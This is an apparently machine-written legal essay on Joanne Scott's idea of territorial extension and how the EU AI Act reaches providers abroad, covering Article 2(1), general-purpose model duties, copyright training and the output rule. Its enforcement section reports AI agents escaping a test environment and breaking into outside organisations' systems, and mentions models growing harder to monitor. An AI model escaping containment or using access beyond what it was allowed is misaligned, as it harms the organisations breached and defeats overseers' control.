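# Joanne Scott's Territorial Extension and the Global Reach of the EU AI Act

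## What is territorial extension, and how does it differ from extraterritoriality?

Territorial extension is a legislative technique that lets a state take account of what happens abroad without claiming authority over everyone in the world. Such a law applies only to people or companies with some link to the state's territory, such as those who want to sell goods there, but whether they comply depends partly on what happened in other countries. The legal scholar Joanne Scott introduced the term in her 2014 article "Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law" to describe how the European Union regulates activity beyond its borders.

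Territorial extension helps to explain how a law made in Brussels can govern what a company does in California. The EU cannot send inspectors into a Californian data centre or arrest an engineer there, but its AI Act may require a company that trains an AI model in California to keep records of that training for officials in Brussels.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own systems. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and either places it on the market (makes it available in the EU for the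 first time) or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a Californian company that sells its own loan-scoring system in France is a provider, and a French bank that scores its customers with that system is a deployer.

### Making rules and enforcing them

International law treats a state's power to make rules separately from its power to enforce them. Kamminga (2020), in the encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality*, defines prescriptive jurisdiction as the authority to lay down legal norms and enforcement jurisdiction as the authority to ensure compliance with them. A third category, adjudicative jurisdiction, is the authority of courts to decide disputes. The leading judgment is still the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice considered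 whether Turkey could try a French ship's officer over a fatal collision on the high seas. The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law allows it, but that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in making rules. Kamminga thinks that states use less discretion than this in practice, and that a state legislating for events abroad needs a sufficient connection with them. This connection can be the nationality of the person acting or a substantial effect on the state's own territory, though states disagree about what counts as substantial.

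This mostly solves the puzzle about California, because the EU can make a rule about what a company does there and enforce it entirely at home, by keeping the product off the EU market or fining the company. *Addressing global environmental concerns through trade* (Cooreman, 2016) describes the same arrangement for import standards. A country that refuses goods made by a polluting process sets a rule for how factories abroad should work, but its officials act only at its own border, and a factory that never exports to that country can ignore the rule.

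Even when a state enforces a rule at home, the rule is acceptable only if the state has a sufficient connection with what it regulates. Scott's distinction between territorial extension and extraterritoriality concerns this connection.

### Scott's distinction

Scott, as quoted by Cooreman, defines extraterritorial measures as those that "impose obligations on persons who do not enjoy a relevant territorial connection" to the state making the rule. Cooreman's example is US sanctions against Iran, which can apply to foreign companies for dealings that have no connection to the United States. Under Scott's definition of territorial extension, also quoted by Cooreman, a measure is "triggered by a territorial connection", but the law requires the regulator applying it to "take into account conduct or circumstances abroad".

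A law must meet both parts of the second definition. Suppose the EU limits the amount of lead in toys. A Chinese manufacturer that sells toys in Germany has to meet the limit, but this is ordinary territorial regulation because a German inspector can check compliance by testing the toy. If the law also required the inspector to ask how the Chinese factory had disposed of its waste, it would be territorial extension. The first definition is harder to apply because it depends on which connections count as "relevant", which the definition alone does not settle.

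Scott argues that it is "extremely rare" for the EU to enact extraterritorial legislation, but that it often uses territorial extension. This allows the EU to govern transactions that mostly take place elsewhere, and to influence the content of other countries' laws and of international law. Scott calls the practice "action-forcing contingent unilateralism", and thinks it is inaccurate to describe it as the EU exporting its own norms. The EU acts alone to push other countries or an international body to take adequate action, and offers to relax or withdraw its rule if they do. Scott says the objectives are generally ones that states have already agreed on internationally. Territorial extension is distinct from the Brussels effect, the spread of EU standards through markets and imitation, which the book containing Scott (2019), *The global reach of EU law*, lists separately.

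The EU's Timber Regulation of 2010 fits the claim about norms quite well. It keeps illegally harvested timber off the EU market, but Ryngaert (2015) points out in *Whither Territoriality* that it defines illegality by the law of the country where the trees grew. In that sense, the EU is enforcing other countries' norms. Ryngaert still has some reservations, because a government that barely enforces its own forestry law may not welcome the EU's help, and importers still have to carry out checks that the EU designed.

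According to Cooreman, Scott also separates measures by what the regulator must examine abroad. For some measures, the regulator examines a single transaction, for example how a producer made a particular shipment of goods. For others, it examines whether a whole country has adopted measures with the same aim. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, for example, was a country-level measure that allowed the European Commission to block transfers of personal data to countries that lacked "an adequate level of protection".

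### The aviation case, step by step

The best-known example is the EU's attempt to charge airlines for their carbon emissions. Under the EU's emissions trading scheme, companies must surrender one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Directive 2008/101/EC brought aviation into the scheme, whatever the airline's nationality.

A US airline that flies from San Francisco to Frankfurt, for example, meets the territorial trigger when it lands at an EU airport. Departing from an EU airport also meets it. The regulator then takes conduct abroad into account by counting emissions from the entire flight, including the hours over North America and the Atlantic. An airline that flies only between San Francisco and Tokyo never meets the trigger, so it has no obligations under the law.

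If a non-EU country adopted its own measures to reduce the climate impact of flights leaving for the EU, the directive required the Commission to consider how the two sets of rules should fit together, and the EU could then exempt incoming flights from that country. A global agreement would also lead the Commission to consider changing the scheme. The directive therefore worked at both of the levels Scott identifies, because it measured each flight and made exemptions depend on what the country of departure had done.

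US airlines and their trade association challenged the scheme in *Air Transport Association of America* (C-366/10) and lost before the EU's Court of Justice in December 2011. The Court accepted that customary international law binds the EU, but said it would review the EU legislature's reading of that law only for "manifest errors of assessment". The legal scholar William Dodge highlights this standard in *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog. The Court's reasoning rested mainly on physical presence. An aircraft at an EU airport is in a member state's territory, and therefore under what the Court called the EU's "unlimited jurisdiction". The operator had chosen to fly that route, and the EU could attach environmental conditions to a commercial activity on its territory, even though part of the pollution came from events elsewhere.

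The Court could instead have relied on the effects of foreign emissions on Europe's climate. Hadjiyianni (2019), in *The Court of Justice of the European Union as a Transnational Actor*, contrasts the aviation judgment with competition cases, where the EU courts have openly endorsed jurisdiction based on effects. Relying on presence made the ruling simpler, but a brief stop on the ground was then enough to bring thousands of kilometres of flight under EU law.

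Cooreman records a coalition of 26 countries opposed to the scheme, a US statute against it, and a Chinese ban on compliance by Chinese airlines. In 2013 the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from most non-EU countries while it waited for a deal at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. In 2017, after ICAO had agreed on a global offsetting scheme, the EU prolonged the suspension. This can be read as contingent unilateralism working as Scott describes, since the EU acted, an international body responded, and the EU held back. But large trading partners had also threatened to retaliate before the EU held back, and the sequence doesn't show whether their threats or ICAO's response mattered more.

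The Court has since extended EU law along similar lines. *Zuchtvieh-Export* (2015) concerned cattle travelling by road from Germany to Uzbekistan. The Court held that EU animal welfare rules cover an entire journey that begins in the EU, including the parts outside the EU. However, the authority at the place of departure may accept realistic plans that give the animals an equivalent level of protection.

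*European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2016) concerned whether the EU's ban on selling animal-tested cosmetics applied when companies had carried out the tests abroad in order to sell in other countries. The Court held that the ban could apply, but only if a company used the resulting data to prove the product's safety for the EU market. Running the tests abroad therefore did not in itself break EU law.

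### Is the territorial link a real limit?

Some lawyers would not accept Scott's distinction between the two categories. Cooreman describes an alternative test from Lorand Bartels, who would ask whether something located or occurring abroad defines the measure. A charge calculated on emissions over Canada looks extraterritorial on that test, wherever the plane lands. Robert Howse and Donald Regan take the opposite view of import rules. They write that foreign producers "may use whatever processes they want, and use them with impunity", as long as they don't bring the products in. Cooreman takes a middle position, arguing that denying any extraterritorial element in the aviation scheme stretches the idea of territory too far, but that the landing is a real link, so it is better to speak of degrees of extraterritoriality.

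Scott's claim that extraterritorial EU legislation is extremely rare follows partly from her definition of extraterritoriality. Under Bartels's test, a good deal more EU legislation would count as extraterritorial. Still, Scott's distinction matters in practice to the companies concerned. A company can avoid territorial extension by staying out of the EU, whereas US sanctions like those on Iran can apply to a company that has stayed out of the United States altogether.

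Ryngaert doubts that this escape achieves much. He accepts Scott's description of the technique but objects to how the EU uses it. He argues that territory once protected states from interference by other states, and that the EU now uses it to impose its rules on them. The EU market is so important that airlines can hardly give it up, so a rule nominally about landing at European airports effectively applies worldwide for economic reasons. The strictest law then displaces the laws of countries whose connection with the flight may be at least as strong.

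Scott's distinction allows a partial reply. The cost of leaving depends on the size of the EU market, and the same rule made by a small country would have the same legal form but leave airlines quite free to go elsewhere. The directive also allowed for relief where the country of departure had acted. But the distinction depends only on whether the regulating state has a connection. It doesn't rank that connection against those of other states or set a point at which leaving becomes too expensive to be a real choice. Cooreman raises the possibility that the lawfulness of such measures should depend on the market power of the state imposing them. That would be a considerable change, because large and small states would then have different legal powers over trade.

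### Where should EU law stop?

Marzal (2024), in *The territorial reach of European Union law*, criticises a broader "global actor" view, in which he includes Scott's work. On this view, the EU promotes universal values, and its law should reach as far as those values require, within the limits of international law. Marzal illustrates his objection with an example from private international law, the field that decides which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. Suppose a statute guarantees compensation to accident victims. If its purpose is to protect the state's own residents, a judge can infer from that purpose whom the statute covers. But a purpose such as protecting the climate has no location, so a judge cannot infer from it where the law stops applying. The limit has to come from outside the purpose, usually as a requirement of some physical link with a member state.

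Marzal instead proposes treating the EU as a "local community", a particular space of social relations with its own values. A judge would then ask whether a given relationship belongs to that community. This at least provides a limit from within EU law, though deciding which relationships belong may be no easier than deciding which territorial connections are relevant.

The issue arose in practice in *Google v CNIL* (2019). EU law sometimes entitles people to have a search engine remove links from the results for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. The Court observed that countries balance privacy against freedom of information differently, and declined to hold that EU law always requires worldwide removal. Kamminga reads the judgment as denying the right any extraterritorial application. Dodge's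 fuller account in a TLB post adds that the Court left member states free to order worldwide removal if they thought it appropriate.

If privacy is a universal value, it is hard to see why protecting it should stop at the European versions of a website. Scott's distinction between territorial extension and extraterritoriality does not explain this either. Google's business in France gave it a territorial connection with the EU, which was enough to trigger the law, but that connection does not determine how much of Google's worldwide service the resulting duty should cover. The distinction is more useful at the earlier stage of identifying who is outside the law altogether.

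### Who keeps the EU within bounds?

Dodge finds the case law of the EU's Court of Justice on the reach of EU legislation underdeveloped and surprisingly permissive. He compares the Court with the US Supreme Court, which presumes that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Court of Justice interprets EU legislation in line with customary international law, but it has used that law to justify a wide reach rather than to restrict it. In *Intel* (2017), for example, it held that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Scott had already concluded from *Zuchtvieh-Export* that "no presumption against extraterritorial extension operates in EU law". Dodge sees perhaps a hint of one in *Google v CNIL*, where the Court looked for clear wording before extending the right to be forgotten beyond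 the EU.

Scott and Dodge draw different lessons from Europe's old complaints about American law. Scott takes the EU's criticisms of US practice to show how much the EU values an international orientation in such legislation. Dodge recalls that European governments used to protest when the United States applied its antitrust law on the basis of effects, and is surprised that the EU now does the same. Both can be right if Europe objected to the United States acting without regard for international goals or other countries' measures. The relief provisions would then matter a great deal, because they separate the EU's practice from the one it criticised. *Intel* also raises a doubt about Scott's first definition, since it is unclear whether an effect alone is a "relevant territorial connection". Scott discussed newer triggers of uncertain status in a second article of the same year, *The new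 EU "extraterritoriality"*.

Krisch (2022) argues in *Jurisdiction Unbound* that the territorial principle has largely stopped constraining the regulation of global business. In practice, a country now needs only a thin connection to a company to claim authority over it, though lawyers still speak of separate national spheres with some overlap at the edges. Multinational companies have such connections with many countries, so many can claim authority at once, and no settled rule decides whose claim comes first. States with large economies end up setting the terms, and jurisdiction works less as a boundary between equals than as a form of global governance by a few powerful countries. Krisch accepts that this can help solve problems that states have failed to solve together, but he thinks it undermines self-government in weaker states and wants new forms of accountability to protect it.

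On Krisch's account, showing that an EU law has a territorial trigger achieves very little, because a trigger is so easy to find. Scott's idea of contingent unilateralism is more useful, because a relief provision gives a foreign government a way to replace the EU's rule with its own. But the EU decides whether the foreign measure is good enough, and the provision is of little use to people whose government doesn't use it. Those people also have limited access to the EU courts. Hadjiyianni, who examines whether judicial review can make up for such gaps in legitimacy, discusses a challenge by Inuit organisations and seal hunters to the EU's ban on trade in seal products. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the dismissal of their entire action as inadmissible, because the ban did not concern any of them individually.

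## How does the AI Act use access to the EU market to govern conduct abroad?

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists, in seven points, the people and organisations the Act covers. Point (c), the output rule, can cover a company that has never offered its system in the EU. The other six points require a clearer link to EU territory, such as a sale, an office or a person located there.

Point (a), the most important, covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU. It applies wherever the providers are based, according to the current text in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2*. The condition for placing a product on the market is easy to meet. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, include products supplied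 in the course of a commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free ...", so a free chatbot counts.

| Point | Who | Territorial trigger | Conduct abroad that counts | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or putting a system into service in the EU | Design, training and testing | Territorial extension |
| (b) | Deployers | Being established or located in the EU | Usually none | Mostly ordinary territorial regulation |
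| (d) | Importers and distributors | Supplying a system on the EU market | Whether the foreign provider of a high-risk system did its checks and paperwork | Territorial extension, through another company in the supply chain |
| (e) | Product manufacturers | Selling a product in the EU with an AI system under their own name | Much the same as for providers | Territorial extension |
| (f) | Authorised representatives | Being established or located in the EU | The foreign provider's records | Territorial extension, through a local agent |
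| (g) | Affected persons | Being located in the EU | None, since this point gives people rights and not duties | Ordinary territorial regulation |

The last column is approximate because a single point can lead to both types of rule. A chatbot provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, and an official in Brussels can check this by opening the chatbot. This is ordinary territorial regulation, like a limit on lead in toys. But a provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, and to check this, an official has to find out what the company did when it built the system, possibly in another country.

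Point (b) depends on where the deployer is and doesn't mention where the deployer uses the system. Read literally, it covers a French bank that uses AI to score loan applicants in Morocco, which would be territorial extension. However, under Article 1, the Act lays down rules for the use of AI systems "in the Union", which suggests that this use falls outside the Act.

Importers are in the EU by definition, and they sell systems that carry a foreign company's name. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024) explains that the EU gave importers duties of their own to make sure foreign systems meet the Act's requirements. General-purpose models have no importers or distributors, though, so a foreign provider has to deal with the EU directly or through a representative.

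### Which duties already apply?

Much of this reach has yet to take effect. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 2(1).

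The AI Act takes effect in stages, which some press reports obscure. A news story carried by Euronext, for example, described the whole Act as kicking in on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, eight of the Act's nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starts in December 2026. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. For now, the duties on models are the best example of the Act regulating conduct abroad.

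### A model trained in the United States

Suppose a Californian company trains a large language model in Texas, tests it in San Francisco, and offers it to customers in the EU.

The company first needs to know when it has placed the model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it can do so by offering the model for download, letting other firms' software call it over the internet, or building it into its own chatbot or app. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

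The company can also stay out of the EU market. If it clearly excludes the EU, including the use of its model in other firms' products for the EU market, the guidelines do not treat it as the model's provider there. Another firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider instead. This preserves the option to stay out, which Scott's idea of territorial extension depends on. However, the second firm then has to answer for training that it did not carry out and may know little about.

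If our company enters the EU market, Article 53 gives it four duties. It must keep technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and, on request, give this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give other firms enough information to build on the model safely and lawfully. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are among the most capable.

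Three of the four duties clearly concern things that happened in Texas or California. The EU requires an account of what went on in the company's data centre, but doesn't tell the company how to run it. The company must start keeping records long before any European customer sees the model.

Article 55 places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties do regulate how the company runs its laboratory. For example, a company may need better security at a data centre in Texas because it sells in Germany. The duty to assess and reduce risks covers those "at Union level", but these include risks that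 arise while the company is still developing the model.

Article 2(8) limits the Act's reach by excluding research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company that trains a model and never releases it has no obligations under the Act. The exclusion's effect is less clear for a company that releases the model or already sells others in the EU.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before entering the EU market, unless its model is open-source and not among the most capable. The representative is a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for the provider. It checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's questions. Freshfields compares the role to the representative that foreign companies appoint under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This partly solves the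 enforcement problem, because officials who cannot search an office in California can at least request the documents from a representative in Dublin. A representative who believes that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

### Does the copyright duty apply to training abroad?

Copyright is the hardest case because the Act relies on copyright rules, which usually apply only within national borders. Companies that train models copy large amounts of text and images, often from the web. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows this kind of copying for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections of material, but rights holders can generally opt out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting those opt-outs.

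The article does not say whether this covers copying done abroad. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that it does, because no provider should gain "a competitive advantage in the Union market by applying lower copyright standards" than the EU's.

*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes an example from the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert. A company does all its data mining and training in Japan, where the law on such copying is more permissive, and then offers the model in the EU. A European rights holder complains that the company ignored an opt-out. The complaint probably fails under ordinary copyright rules, because the law of the country where the copying took place applies, and the copying was lawful in Japan. But if recital 106 is right, the company has still broken the AI Act.

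Quintais, whose policy brief was for a think tank that Meta and Google funded for the project, thinks recital 106 goes too far. Recitals are not binding and can help explain an article but not add a rule to it, which Quintais argues this one does. The other objection is that copyright is territorial, so the EU's mining rules do not apply to copying in Japan, and no more mining happens when the model later arrives in Europe. It would then be strange to fine a company for failing to comply with EU copyright law when it had complied with all the copyright law that applied to it.

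Giuseppe Abbamonte, by contrast, reads the recital as a "market entry requirement". He derives the duty from Article 2(1)(a), because anyone who sells a model in the EU must meet the EU's conditions, as with any other regulated product. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga take a similar view, and even say that EU copyright directives thereby gain direct effect against private companies outside the EU. But they accept that offering a model in Europe does not bring the earlier copying under European copyright law. They defend a separate duty under the AI Act, and a company that breached it would face a fine from the Commission but not an infringement claim.

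The market-entry reading is a straightforward case of territorial extension and is not unusual for EU product law, but the binding text may not support it. Article 2(1)(a) makes the Japanese-trained model subject to Article 53(1)(c), which only requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law may impose no obligations on someone who copies in Japan. The market-entry reading therefore needs the recital to add to the article's requirements, not just explain them. Quintais seems to have the stronger argument about the text, though a court that gave more weight to the Act's purpose could well disagree. The EU could have settled the matter by adding a sentence to the article.

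Eleonora Rosati tries to find the link in copyright law itself. She argues that if copying is functionally essential to a model that a company then offers in the EU, the copying belongs to a larger process connected with the EU. Quintais replies that EU law treats mining a work and marketing a trained model as separate acts under separate rules. Rosati's argument would also cover a great deal, since almost any step in making a product is essential to it.

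Peukert's intermediate solution would apply the duty only if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais had some sympathy for this in an earlier blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, and argued that scraping with a clear link to EU territory would fall under EU law anyway. The later brief is more doubtful, because websites often keep copies on servers around the world, and it may be impossible to tell which one a crawler used. In a 2012 trademark case, the EU's Court of Justice declined to base jurisdiction on a server of "uncertain location".

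Under any of these readings, the duty falls on model providers, many of which use datasets that other organisations have collected. Article 53 does not apply to those organisations, wherever they work, because they are not model providers.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show compliance, did not resolve the dispute. Quintais found that earlier drafts had encouraged providers to respect EU copyright standards wherever they trained, but that the third draft no longer mentioned recital 106. In the final version of July 2025, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. The commitment has no territorial limit. A signatory that follows it everywhere largely avoids the problem, at least for its own crawling, but the commitment doesn't show what the law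 requires of a company that hasn't signed.

The Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon either. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about the use of its articles by Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser examines whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports his separate view that using publishers' articles in the chatbot's answers may breach copyright rules. The opinion is not binding, but if the judges agree with him about admissibility, they will not need to rule on foreign training.

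The dispute has also had some influence outside the EU. In *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, Shemtov (2026) uses the AI Act as a warning to the United Kingdom. He argues that attempts to export copyright standards through market access have an uncertain legal basis and may not achieve their aims.

### Enforcement against companies outside the EU

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

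The duty to summarise training data is the easiest for outsiders to check, because providers must publish the summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a research group's search in early August. The group found 39 summaries and thought another 20 models should have had one, excluding models with a 2027 deadline. It graded 38 of the summaries, mostly at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them, so rights holders could not tell from a summary whether a company had used their site. The count of missing summaries is preliminary, and some gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL accepts that this might be allowed if Sol is built on Luna.

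AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or several other well-known developers. Chinese providers are a harder test of the Act's reach than American ones. A company with large European revenues has a lot to lose from a fine or a ban, but one that lets anyone download its model for free may earn very little in the EU, and the Commission can do little about copies people already have. The open-source exemption doesn't cover the summary, so these developers are still legally required to publish one, but the EU has less leverage to make them do it.

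The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had hacked outside organisations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, by September, was mentioning the power to recall models.

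Both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In October the Commission formally asked for more. Uuk (2026) summarised its questions in late November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

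Any investigation will have to deal with the exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8). Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it puts these incidents beyond the Act, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The AI Act's exclusion covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it fits a test of an unreleased model much better than a test of one that Europeans could already use. Testing "in real world conditions" falls outside the exclusion, but it isn't obvious that this describes a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment. The Commission's best argument may be that Article 55 expressly mentions risks that stem from development. A company that already sells one of the most capable models in the EU has to assess those risks, and an escape during testing could be evidence that it assessed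 them badly.

Selling in Europe brings a company under the Act, but Article 55 concerns risks at Union level, so not every accident in the company's American laboratory is a matter for EU regulators. It matters whether an escaped AI agent reached European systems or could have done so. The Commission's question about where the EU was affected bears directly on this.

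## Does the rule on AI output used in the EU go beyond territorial extension?

The output rule, Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act, applies to providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a credit score and a generated picture both count.

The rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. Suppose a Californian company keeps its language model off the EU market, and a customer in Brazil builds the model into its own software and uses the software to write a report for a client in Paris. The report does not bring the Californian company under the Act's rules for models. If the company had instead sold the Brazilian customer a finished chatbot, it would be supplying an AI system, and the output rule could apply.

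### Why the rule exists

Without the rule, firms could avoid the Act by having AI work done abroad and importing only the result. *Recital 22* describes an EU company that hires a foreign contractor for a task involving a high-risk AI system. The contractor receives data from the EU, runs the system in its own country and sends back the output. Nobody sells or uses the system in the EU, so the Act's other rules on scope do not cover the contractor. The recital says the Act should cover the contractor anyway, to prevent circumvention and to protect people in the EU.

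The EU customer may have no duties either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a company as a deployer only if it takes responsibility for the decision to use AI and for how it is used. A company that commissions an advert and leaves those decisions to the agency is not a deployer. If the same reasoning applies to recruitment, an EU employer that only buys a ranked list of candidates could be outside the Act, and without the output rule the contractor would be too.

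The Act's definition of a provider fits the output rule badly, because it describes someone who places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there. On a strict reading, a company that has sold its software only in India might not be a provider. A court would probably reject that reading, because the output rule expressly names providers, and this would add nothing if the term covered only those who sell in the EU, who already come under point (a).

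### Does the company have to intend the use?

Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article says only "used". Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* reports that the European Parliament had put intention in the binding text, and that it was moved to the recital in the final negotiations.

Hickman and Harper, in *The EU AI Act’s extraterritorial scope*, give an example in which intention decides whether the Act applies. A British design studio uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan company, which later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. As the article is worded, the Act now applies to the studio, although the studio never knew that the logo would be used in France. Even a contract that banned use in the EU would not have kept the studio outside the Act, because the rule would apply as soon as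 the customer broke the contract. If the rule covers only output that the studio intended for use in the EU, the Act does not apply to it.

The logo example is less alarming than it looks, because a company can be within the Act's scope and have almost no duties. Generating an ordinary logo is not a high-risk use, and the logo is not a deep fake. Being within scope matters much more for a provider of software that scores borrowers, because it has to test and document the system in advance, and starting after a customer has sent a score to Germany would be too late.

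The principle that a recital cannot add to an article helps companies in the copyright dispute but hurts them here, because they need recital 22 to supply a condition that the article lacks. Still, the Act doesn't define what it means to use an output, so a court has some room to read the recital as explaining the word "used".

Bartylla doubts that intention would make much practical difference. Providers generally don't care where their systems' output ends up, so in his view the intention has to be that of the deployer or other user. He thinks knowledge should be enough, and that nearly all users would know they were using an output in the EU. This would protect the design studio, but a provider could still come under the Act because of what its customer intended.

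The GDPR is narrower. Under Article 3(2), it applies to a company with no EU establishment only if its data processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A company can therefore stay outside Article 3(2) through its own choice of customers and what it does with their data, whereas the output rule, read literally, also depends on what its customers do later.

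The European Commission has moved some way towards the GDPR's approach. Its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) restated the output rule without mentioning intention. Its July 2026 guidelines on transparency duties, such as labelling deep fakes, are more cautious. If a foreign provider has not put its system on the EU market or into service there, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger the duties. A foreign deployer has duties if it foresees that people will use the output in the EU, but not if the content arrives through channels it could neither foresee nor control. The word "unauthorised" suggests that a contractual ban on EU use would help a provider after all, although authorities could still treat the output itself as non-compliant.

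The Commission interprets foresight broadly, though. It considers that a deployer who posts a deep fake on the globally accessible internet foresees its use in the EU. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the mere fact that people in the EU can open a company's website does not show that the company is offering them anything.

The July guidelines are not binding and concern only the transparency duties. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers which systems count as high-risk and does not address the output rule. No court appears to have ruled on the rule yet. Even the Act's bans, which have applied longest, had led to no announced enforcement action after about a year, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a review by the privacy think tank FPF.

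### Where does someone use an output?

An AI system can run in one country, inform a decision in a second and affect a person in a third. Bartylla separates outsourcing from offshoring to work out which of these places counts. In outsourcing, someone in the EU has a foreign contractor run the AI and send back the result, as in recital 22. In offshoring, the organisation that wants the output runs the AI itself, outside the EU.

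For outsourcing, Bartylla proposes that a contractor's AI output is used in the EU if supplying the AI system instead of its output would have placed that system on the EU market.

Suppose a Dutch retailer sends 2,000 job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with AI and returns a shortlist. If the contractor had sold the ranking software to the retailer, it would have placed the software on the EU market. It sends only the shortlist, but the output rule still applies because the retailer uses the shortlist in the EU. The contractor is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the software. If it bought the software from an American company, that company is the provider and may also come under the Act, though it has never dealt with the retailer.

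Recruitment systems are high-risk, so these duties will start in December 2027. *The ‘Bouncing Ball’ Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024) lists arranging human oversight and keeping the system's logs among deployers' duties. The American company would have the heavier duties of a provider.

Offshoring is a harder case, for which Bartylla proposes three steps. Bartylla rejects, for most cases, the obvious test of whether the AI poses a risk to someone in the EU.

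The first step covers AI that controls a physical environment, such as the temperature of a server farm. The output is used where the server farm is, even if a cooling failure would harm people in the EU who depend on the servers.

The second step covers most other cases. Many activities under the AI Act already come under another EU law that addresses similar risks, such as the GDPR, banking law or anti-discrimination law. Bartylla would treat the output as used in the EU only if that law covers the activity. His main reason is that these laws already balance protection against cross-border trade. EU banking law, for example, does not cover some relationships that a customer initiated with a foreign bank, and he sees no evidence that the AI Act was meant to change this. Companies would also find the rule easier to predict.

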